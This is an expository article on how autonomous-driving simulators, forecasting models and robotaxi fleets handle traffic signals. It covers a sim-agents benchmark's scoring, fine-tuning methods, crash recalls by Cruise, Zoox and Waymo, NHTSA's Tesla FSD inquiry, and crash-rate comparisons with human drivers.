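The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark that Montali and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores simulators by how probable the recorded traffic would be under the simulation. Counting collisions or violations isn't enough to judge a simulator, because cars that never move don't collide or run red lights. An entrant receives about a second of a scene from WOMD and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users.

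The benchmark then compares features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. For each feature, it makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the recorded ones. If $p_t$ is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value at time $t$, the score for that feature is

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

The overall realism score is a weighted average of these feature scores across all scenes. It tends to be higher when a model's simulations vary. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different simulations from Wayformer scored 11% higher than 32 copies of its most probable one. In 2023, 32 copies of the true recording scored only 0.722. The histogram pools values from different times, so a car whose speed changes during the recording can't get a perfect score.

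The original version had no measure for traffic lights. Waymo added a red-light measure in 2025, with a weight of 0.05. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, angular acceleration has the same weight, while collisions and leaving the road have weights of 0.25 each.

### What a weight of 0.05 rewards

With this weight, a simulator in which every vehicle ran every red light would lose at most 0.05 points. The leading models score about 0.98 on the measure, partly because many vehicles never approach a red light during the eight seconds. Raising that score to 1 would add 0.001 to the overall score, the same as raising the speed score from 0.39 to 0.41.

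For example, an entry called comBOT scored 0.963 on red lights, the lowest of eight published methods and nearly twice as far from perfect as most of the others. It still ranked above three models that did better on red lights, because its scores on other measures more than made up the difference.

A higher weight wouldn't necessarily make simulated drivers more obedient, because the benchmark's stated aim is to match human behaviour. Suppose human drivers run the light in a share $p$ of cases and simulated drivers in a share $q$. The average log-likelihood of the recordings is

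$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A simulator with no violations would treat a recorded violation as impossible. Montali and colleagues make a similar point about collisions. They warn that minimizing these could remove distracted drivers from the simulation, although such drivers exist on real roads.

The benchmark's formula may not fully serve this aim, because it averages likelihoods across scenes rather than their logarithms. With one relevant vehicle per scene, the expected score is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, where $p$ is the probability that a human driver runs the light and $q$ is the probability that a simulated driver does. When most humans obey the light, this score is highest at $q = 0$. If 1% of human drivers ran the light, a simulator that matched them would score 0.980 and one with perfectly obedient drivers 0.990. The effect may be weaker in the real calculation,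 which combines several vehicles in a scene.

A simulator could match the human violation rate exactly and still produce far too many dangerous violations. The rate counts a driver who misjudges a yellow and crosses 0.2 s late the same as one who enters the intersection midway through a long red. The first driver is unlikely to meet cross traffic, because it hasn't started moving yet.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

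Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate recorded movements but doesn't directly penalize running a red light. It corrects the model gradually, so it can't easily use a yes-or-no outcome of a whole simulation, such as whether a car ran the light. Reinforcement learning can use that outcome because it needs only a score for the result.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation* applied reinforcement learning to SMART, which builds trajectories from a fixed vocabulary of short movements. The resulting model, SMART-R1, simulates a scene and receives the benchmark's realism score as its reward. Training makes the chosen movements more probable if the score is above 0.77 and less probable if it is below. A penalty limits how far the model departs from its earlier behaviour. Rounds of ordinary fine-tuning before and after this stage keep its simulations close to recorded driving.

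SMART-R1 led the 2025 leaderboard when its developers submitted it, with a realism score of 0.7858 against 0.7814 for the original SMART. Its red-light score rose only from 0.9809 to 0.9817. After weighting, that increase accounts for about 1% of the overall gain. The paper describes the gains on safety measures as particularly notable, which is hard to accept for red lights. The training reward covers a whole scene, so one car's violation barely changes it, and the model gets little information about which car was at fault. The researchers note that the same method could use other rewards, and one for obeying lights would be a more direct test.

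The method was also sensitive to its settings. Three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms produced worse realism scores than ordinary fine-tuning alone, and so did moving the threshold from 0.77 to 0.78.

### Counting violations directly

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, left the simulator unchanged and added a second model, an evaluator, to steer it. They simulated 15,000 scenes 32 times each and used automatic rules to label collisions, red-light violations, unexplained stops and other faults. The evaluator learned to give each movement a score $R$ between 0 and 1, with low scores for movements that lead to a fault. During a simulation, their system, CRAFT, adjusts the probability of each candidate movement:

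$$P_{\text{new}} \propto P_{\text{old}}\, e^{2R}.$$

Suppose the simulator gives a car a 90% chance of continuing towards a red light and a 10% chance of braking, and the evaluator scores continuing at 0.1 and braking at 0.9. The system then raises the chance of braking to about 35%. It repeats this at every step, so the car has several opportunities to brake before the line.

The next table shows the results on WOMD. A signal violation here means either running a red light or standing still at a green one. CAT-K is a version of SMART fine-tuned on its own simulations, and R1Sim uses reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards.

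| Traffic | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a signal violation | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 5.2% | 20.7% | |
| SMART | 15.1% | 38.8% | 0.763 |
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 36.5% | 0.765 |
| R1Sim | 15.5% | 36.6% | |
| SMART with CRAFT | 11.9% | 25.9% | 0.719 |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 10.8% | 26.6% | 0.719 |

CRAFT reduced both kinds of fault much more than R1Sim did. The rate of red-light running among simulated road users fell from 3.5% to 2.3% with CAT-K and from 3.9% to 2.1% with SMART. But the evaluator learned from rules much like those used to score the test, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

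The safer simulations scored lower on realism. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, which rewards simulations for reproducing recorded behaviour even when the recording doesn't show its cause. In one of their examples, a recorded car slows down, probably because of something that Waymo's sensors didn't capture. CAT-K copies this and stops in the middle of an empty road, while CRAFT keeps driving and gets a lower score.

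That explains part of the drop, but CRAFT also seems to have made the simulations less varied. With CAT-K alone, the average error over the 32 simulations was 3.88 m and the best one's error was 1.99 m. With CRAFT added, the figures were 3.55 m and 3.34 m, so the 32 simulations must have been much more alike. This is a disadvantage for testing an autonomous vehicle, which needs to encounter both drivers who stop for a yellow light and drivers who don't.

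### What the simulated drivers can't learn

The replayed recordings are an odd benchmark because they contain signal violations in 20.7% of scenes, and human drivers don't run reds nearly that often. Some of these violations are drivers stopped at a green light, including those rightly waiting to turn left on a permissive green. Many others probably come from the wrong light colours that Yan and colleagues found in WOMD. The same errors affect the simulations. If a green light is labelled red, a simulated car that correctly drives on counts as a violator, and CRAFT's evaluator learns to discourage driving on.

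A simulator may also lack the information its vehicles need to obey traffic lights. Liang points out that WOMD's test scenes include only the first second of the lights' states, and the SUMO simulations kept the last known colour for the rest of the time. If the benchmark checks violations against the lights as they actually changed, a simulated driver can run a red light that the simulator could not have predicted.

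Red-light runners are even harder to reproduce, because recordings contain few of them and SUMO's traffic, which always obeys the signals, contains none. IntTrajSim's violations can't replace real examples, because they come from a fault on one approach, not from driver behavior. Developers can add a red-light runner by hand, as Cao and colleagues did in their Orlando simulation, but must then decide how late and how fast the driver enters, and whether the driver brakes on seeing another car.

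## Crashes, recalls and fleet records

Real traffic contains the late and reckless drivers that simulators lack, and companies have to report what happens when their vehicles meet them. Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report with NHTSA. In a robotaxi recall, the company updates the software on its own fleet. In the four recalls described below, the company had finished the update before it filed the report.

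### An oncoming car that did not turn right

On 3 June 2022, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began an unprotected (permissive) left turn in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The taxi's software predicted that the car would turn right.

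If the oncoming car had turned right, its path would have merged with the taxi's at the entrance to the side street. An emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a collision there, stopping the taxi partway through its turn. But the oncoming car moved out of the turning lane, went straight on and hit the taxi's right rear side. Braking made sense if the car was about to turn, but it left the taxi in the path of a car going straight. Shepardson (2022) reported for Reuters that the crash injured two people.

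Cruise said the prediction was reasonable because the car was in a right-turn lane, but the car's speed was evidence against a turn. A car slowing from 40 mph (17.9 m/s) to 5.5 m/s, the cornering speed in the earlier example, needs 48 m if it brakes comfortably at 3 m/s², or 18 m if it brakes at 8 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. Cruise didn't publish how far the car was from the corner when the taxi braked, so it is unclear whether the car could physically still have turned. The colour of the light would have helped little, because a green light permits both turning right and going straight.

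A forecast that gave substantial weight to both futures could have helped here, even without identifying the right one, because it would have let the planner look for an action that was safe in either. Cruise concluded that its updated software, with better prediction, would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, but it didn't describe the test behind that conclusion.

Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one crash to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. The police considered the other driver most at fault. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed the recall because NHTSA suggested it. Recall counts therefore depend partly on negotiation between a company and its regulator, so a similar error at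 another company might never lead to a recall.

### Too much braking and too little

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued two recalls in 2025 for errors with opposite consequences. The first recall followed two crashes. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating to overtake ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted that they would collide, so the vehicle braked, and the braking led to a crash.

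NHTSA investigated and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox told the agency that neither braking problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes minor, but it filed a recall in March 2025.

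A month later, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles and describes the problem as an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could predict that it would continue into the lane. The robotaxi might then plan its path on that basis and detect the error too late to avoid the stationary car. Zoox doesn't say what path the robotaxi chose, but it may have steered for the space that the other car was expected to vacate.

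Zoox found that this could happen only above 40 mph. A vehicle that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 13 m to stop from 25 mph and 29 m from 40 mph, so a Zoox vehicle probably had time to correct the mistake at lower speeds. The company stopped all driverless operations after the crash, resumed them within days on roads with low speed limits, and had updated every vehicle after nine days.

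In both the San Francisco crash and the Las Vegas driveway crash, the software predicted a movement or a collision that didn't happen. The vehicle braked needlessly in San Francisco and failed to brake in time in Las Vegas, so making it more cautious in general can't fix both errors. The driveway error would also matter at traffic lights, where drivers who want to turn right on red often creep forward and stop again.

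Waymo's recall in February 2024 followed two collisions with the same towed pickup. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion, and a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

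Waymo doesn't explain the error in detail, but many forecasting methods assume that a vehicle moves roughly in the direction it faces, or at least along a lane, and the pickup did neither. A joint forecast that treated the truck and the pickup as one moving object would have avoided the problem if the perception system recognized the tow. As the second collision illustrates, all 444 vehicles in the recall could make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a second human driver might well have steered around the pickup.

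### Tesla and red lights

Other failures at traffic lights start with the automated vehicle's own behaviour. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD switched on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Some of the incidents happened at red lights, while in others the car entered an oncoming lane or went straight from a turning lane.

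In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle, and four of the six caused injuries. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that site.

At least some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before driving on. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, investigators took this as a sign that the system's decisions were at fault, not its cameras. NHTSA drew no such conclusion when it opened the case, and stopping first doesn't prove it, because a car could stop correctly and then mistake the next lane's green arrow for its own light. Some drivers also complained that their screen had shown the wrong colour.

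In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, including how the system had classified the signal, whether that was accurate, and what the car planned to do. The answers could show whether the error was in perception or planning, and whether neighbouring cars played a part. A system that relies on other vehicles instead of the light might set off when the queue beside it does, but there is no public evidence that FSD did this.

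Better forecasts of other vehicles might have prevented some of the collisions, since a car that has wrongly entered a junction can still brake for crossing traffic, but they would not have made these cars obey the light.

According to Sina, the investigation had not led to a recall by early September 2026 and was still a preliminary evaluation, which is the first stage of NHTSA's process. The article puts the number of violations at about 80, which matches the total of 62 complaints, 14 company reports and 4 media reports in the information request. Several reports can describe the same event, so there may have been fewer than 80 incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis. That investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

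The public record on Tesla is also incomplete. In July 2025, a Tesla in New Jersey ran a stop sign and killed the driver of a car that was turning left. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that driver assistance was on, but blacked out parts of the public report. Local news stories hadn't mentioned driver assistance. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same difficulty with more recent deaths. Without the missing details, outsiders can't tell whether a car missed a sign or wrongly predicted what another vehicle would do.

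### Dark signals

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and a number of Waymo's taxis stopped at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals dark at once, these requests piled up.

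By that account, the confirmation step was the bottleneck. Better forecasts might have reduced the need for confirmation, because crossing a four-way stop depends on predicting who will go next. But forecasting is harder there than at a working light, because drivers disagree about whose turn it is and some don't realize they have to stop.

The training data could make this worse. Many light states are missing from WOMD, so a model trained on it would learn that an unknown light is usually a working light that the car can't see. In a power cut, however, an unknown light is one that has gone dark, and nobody has a green. To teach the model the difference, a developer would have to give it a separate code for dark signals and enough examples of them.

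### When someone else runs the red

In August 2023, a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise taxi that had entered a San Francisco junction on green. The fire engine had moved into the lane for oncoming traffic to get past the red light. Cruise said that buildings hid the fire engine until it was close to the junction, that its unusual lane made its path harder to predict, and that the taxi braked but couldn't stop in time. Slowing down at the sound of the siren would probably have gained more time than a better forecast, which might have gained a fraction of a second.

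An automated vehicle with a clear view may need little forecasting to avoid a red-light runner. Suppose it has a green light and is travelling at 15 m/s, and a car on the cross street, also travelling at 15 m/s, is going to run the red. Both would reach the point where their paths cross, 10 m past the other car's stop line, at the same moment. If the automated vehicle responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 22 m to stop.

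It can therefore wait until both vehicles are 22 m from the conflict point. By then the other car is only 12 m from its stop line and would need to brake at more than 9 m/s² to stop there. Few cars can do that even on a dry road, so a violation is almost certain, whatever the driver intends.

A comfortable stop at 3 m/s² needs 45 m. At that distance, the other car is 35 m from its stop line and could still stop by braking at 3.2 m/s², as many ordinary drivers would. To brake gently, the automated vehicle would have to predict the violation while the other car could still stop, and it would often be wrong. Braking for every car that might run a red would also cause rear-end crashes like those that led to Zoox's first recall.

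Police and company reports rarely contain enough detail to repeat this calculation for a real crash. The calculation requires both vehicles' speeds, their distances at each moment and when the automated vehicle could first detect the other one.

### Waymo's record at intersections

Investigators can learn what went wrong from an individual crash, but to measure how often crashes happen, researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the distance it has driven and compare the result with the crash rate of human drivers. This research mainly covers Waymo because it publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors mostly don't.

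*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-reported crashes of this type than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).

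Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes with a reported injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
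| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The intersection result has barely changed as the mileage has grown nearly fivefold. If we treat the benchmark as exact, chance variation in a count of 15 puts the reduction between roughly 94% and 98%. Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars have avoided, although the table doesn't separate intersections with traffic lights from those without.

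### Choosing the human benchmark

The expected figures depend on several choices. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, it adds injury crashes that people never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. If $r$ is the police-reported rate, $M$ the distance driven and $u$ the unreported share, the expected number of crashes is

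$$E = \frac{rM}{1-u}.$$

With $u = 0.32$, this correction raises the human figure by 47%. Without it, the expected number of intersection crashes would be about 275 instead of 404, and Waymo's 15 would still be 95% fewer. The correction matters much more for rear-end crashes. Without it, the expected number would drop from 169 to about 115, and Waymo's count would be 23% fewer than expected, instead of 48% fewer.

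Crashes in which an airbag opened offer another check, because Waymo makes no correction for unreported crashes in this category. Waymo's vehicles had 12 such crashes at intersections, 95% fewer than the expected 241. A reduction this large is hard to attribute to differences in reporting.

The choice of area is more contentious. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix), so the reduction looks larger in San Francisco, at 90% compared with 71%. An independent study instead found a larger reduction in Phoenix.

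### What independent researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger carried out that study at IIHS (*Rise of the machines*, 2026). They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. The distinction matters because the federal rule used to cover trivial contacts that human drivers never report. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on, only 22% met the standard, even counting doubtful cases.

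Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. The injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

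The benchmark probably explains part of the disagreement about San Francisco. IIHS used crashes and mileage for whole urban areas, including quieter places where Waymo seldom drove. This would make the human crash rate too low for a fair comparison. Waymo's weighting corrects for this but depends on a model of how risk varies across the city. The two figures also cover different years and different kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may also contribute.

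IIHS relied on mileage from Waymo and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote themselves. Such descriptions can leave out relevant facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the same kind of federal reports, then compared its labels with the separate data fields in each report. In 46% of the crashes where a field named a police agency, the model chose the label "not reportable" although the description never mentioned the police. The people who read the descriptions for IIHS could have missed serious crashes for the same reason. But they would have had to miss about 139 to erase Waymo's advantage, more than twice as many as they found.

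Jang mainly examined what types of crashes driverless vehicles have, rather than how often they crash. This doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. Permissive left turns risk crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. The share of crashes that were of this type was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable.

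Combining this with IIHS's overall rate gives a rough per-mile estimate for these turning crashes. If driverless cars crash 32% as often as humans, and the share of their crashes that involve turning is 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, their turning-crash rate is about 7% to 15% of the human rate. This 85% to 93% reduction is close to Waymo's own intersection result. However, the estimate mixes two samples, since about a fifth of Jang's driverless crashes involved companies other than Waymo, mostly Cruise.

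The language model's errors are another weakness. Its crash types matched the federal data only 74% of the time, and the data fields aren't enough to confirm whether a vehicle turned across another's path. As a check, Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The driverless share was still lower, at 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But the ratio rose to 1.24 after Jang adjusted the human crashes to resemble the driverless vehicles' operating conditions, so this crude check is inconclusive.

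### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it while still driving worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on existing traffic. It says a comparison with attentive, sober drivers would be valuable, but nobody can calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

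*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for a stricter benchmark, drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety systems. Having newer cars is therefore not the main reason for Waymo's advantage. But liability claims mostly cover crashes for which the insured vehicle may be to blame, so they are a weaker measure of how well it avoids crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

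Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers', and Cruise's was significantly higher. Each company had driven only about a million driverless miles or less at the time, but the difference is still a reason not to generalize from Waymo's results to all driverless cars.

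*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates also call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. It accepts that its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. IIHS mainly criticizes the federal system, which doesn't require companies to report mileage. Without mileage figures, nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors.

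### How much of this comes from forecasting

The intersection result gives some indication of how Waymo's cars handle other drivers. If every two-vehicle crash has one driver at fault, half the drivers in those crashes did nothing wrong. A car that never made a mistake, but was no better than a human at avoiding other people's, would therefore still have about half as many crashes as the average driver. That would mean about 202 injury crashes at intersections over Waymo's mileage, but Waymo's cars had 15.

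Waymo's cars must therefore also avoid most of the intersection crashes that other drivers would have caused, unless the benchmark is badly wrong or the cars rarely get into those situations. Rear-end crashes fit the same reasoning. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, however well it predicts the impact.

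A driverless vehicle can avoid some crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes without predicting their movements well. All-round sensors and a quick response are enough to avoid some red-light runners, as the calculation above showed. Waiting a moment after the light turns green avoids others. Driving more slowly can also prevent injuries when a crash does happen. Jang found that in crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human drivers. Some of those vehicles may have braked because their software predicted that the other car would not stop. Others may have braked only once the danger was obvious, or may already have been stationary.

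Route choice could have a large effect too. After its 2022 crash, Cruise temporarily stopped its whole fleet from making unprotected left turns. A fleet that did this permanently would have almost no left-turn crashes, even with a poor forecasting model. Its crash rate per mile would fall, and so would the share of turning crashes that Jang measured. To rule out the effect of route choice, researchers would need crashes per left turn for both robotaxis and humans. Cruise's figure of one crash in 123,560 turns is a rare example, but there is no matching human figure.

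Recalls have the opposite bias, because they include only forecasts that failed badly enough to attract attention. No report follows when a wrong forecast leads to harmless braking or a correct one prevents a crash. The four recalls therefore prove that forecasting errors can cause collisions, but can't show how common the errors are or how many crashes good forecasts prevent.

A company could isolate the effect of forecasting by replaying its close calls in simulation and comparing the results from its current forecasting model with those from an older model, or from the same model with traffic lights removed from its input. Zoox used simulation to find the speed above which its prediction error mattered, and Cruise determined that its new software would have avoided the 2022 crash. Neither recall report includes the simulated runs, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement came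 from the forecast rather than the planner.
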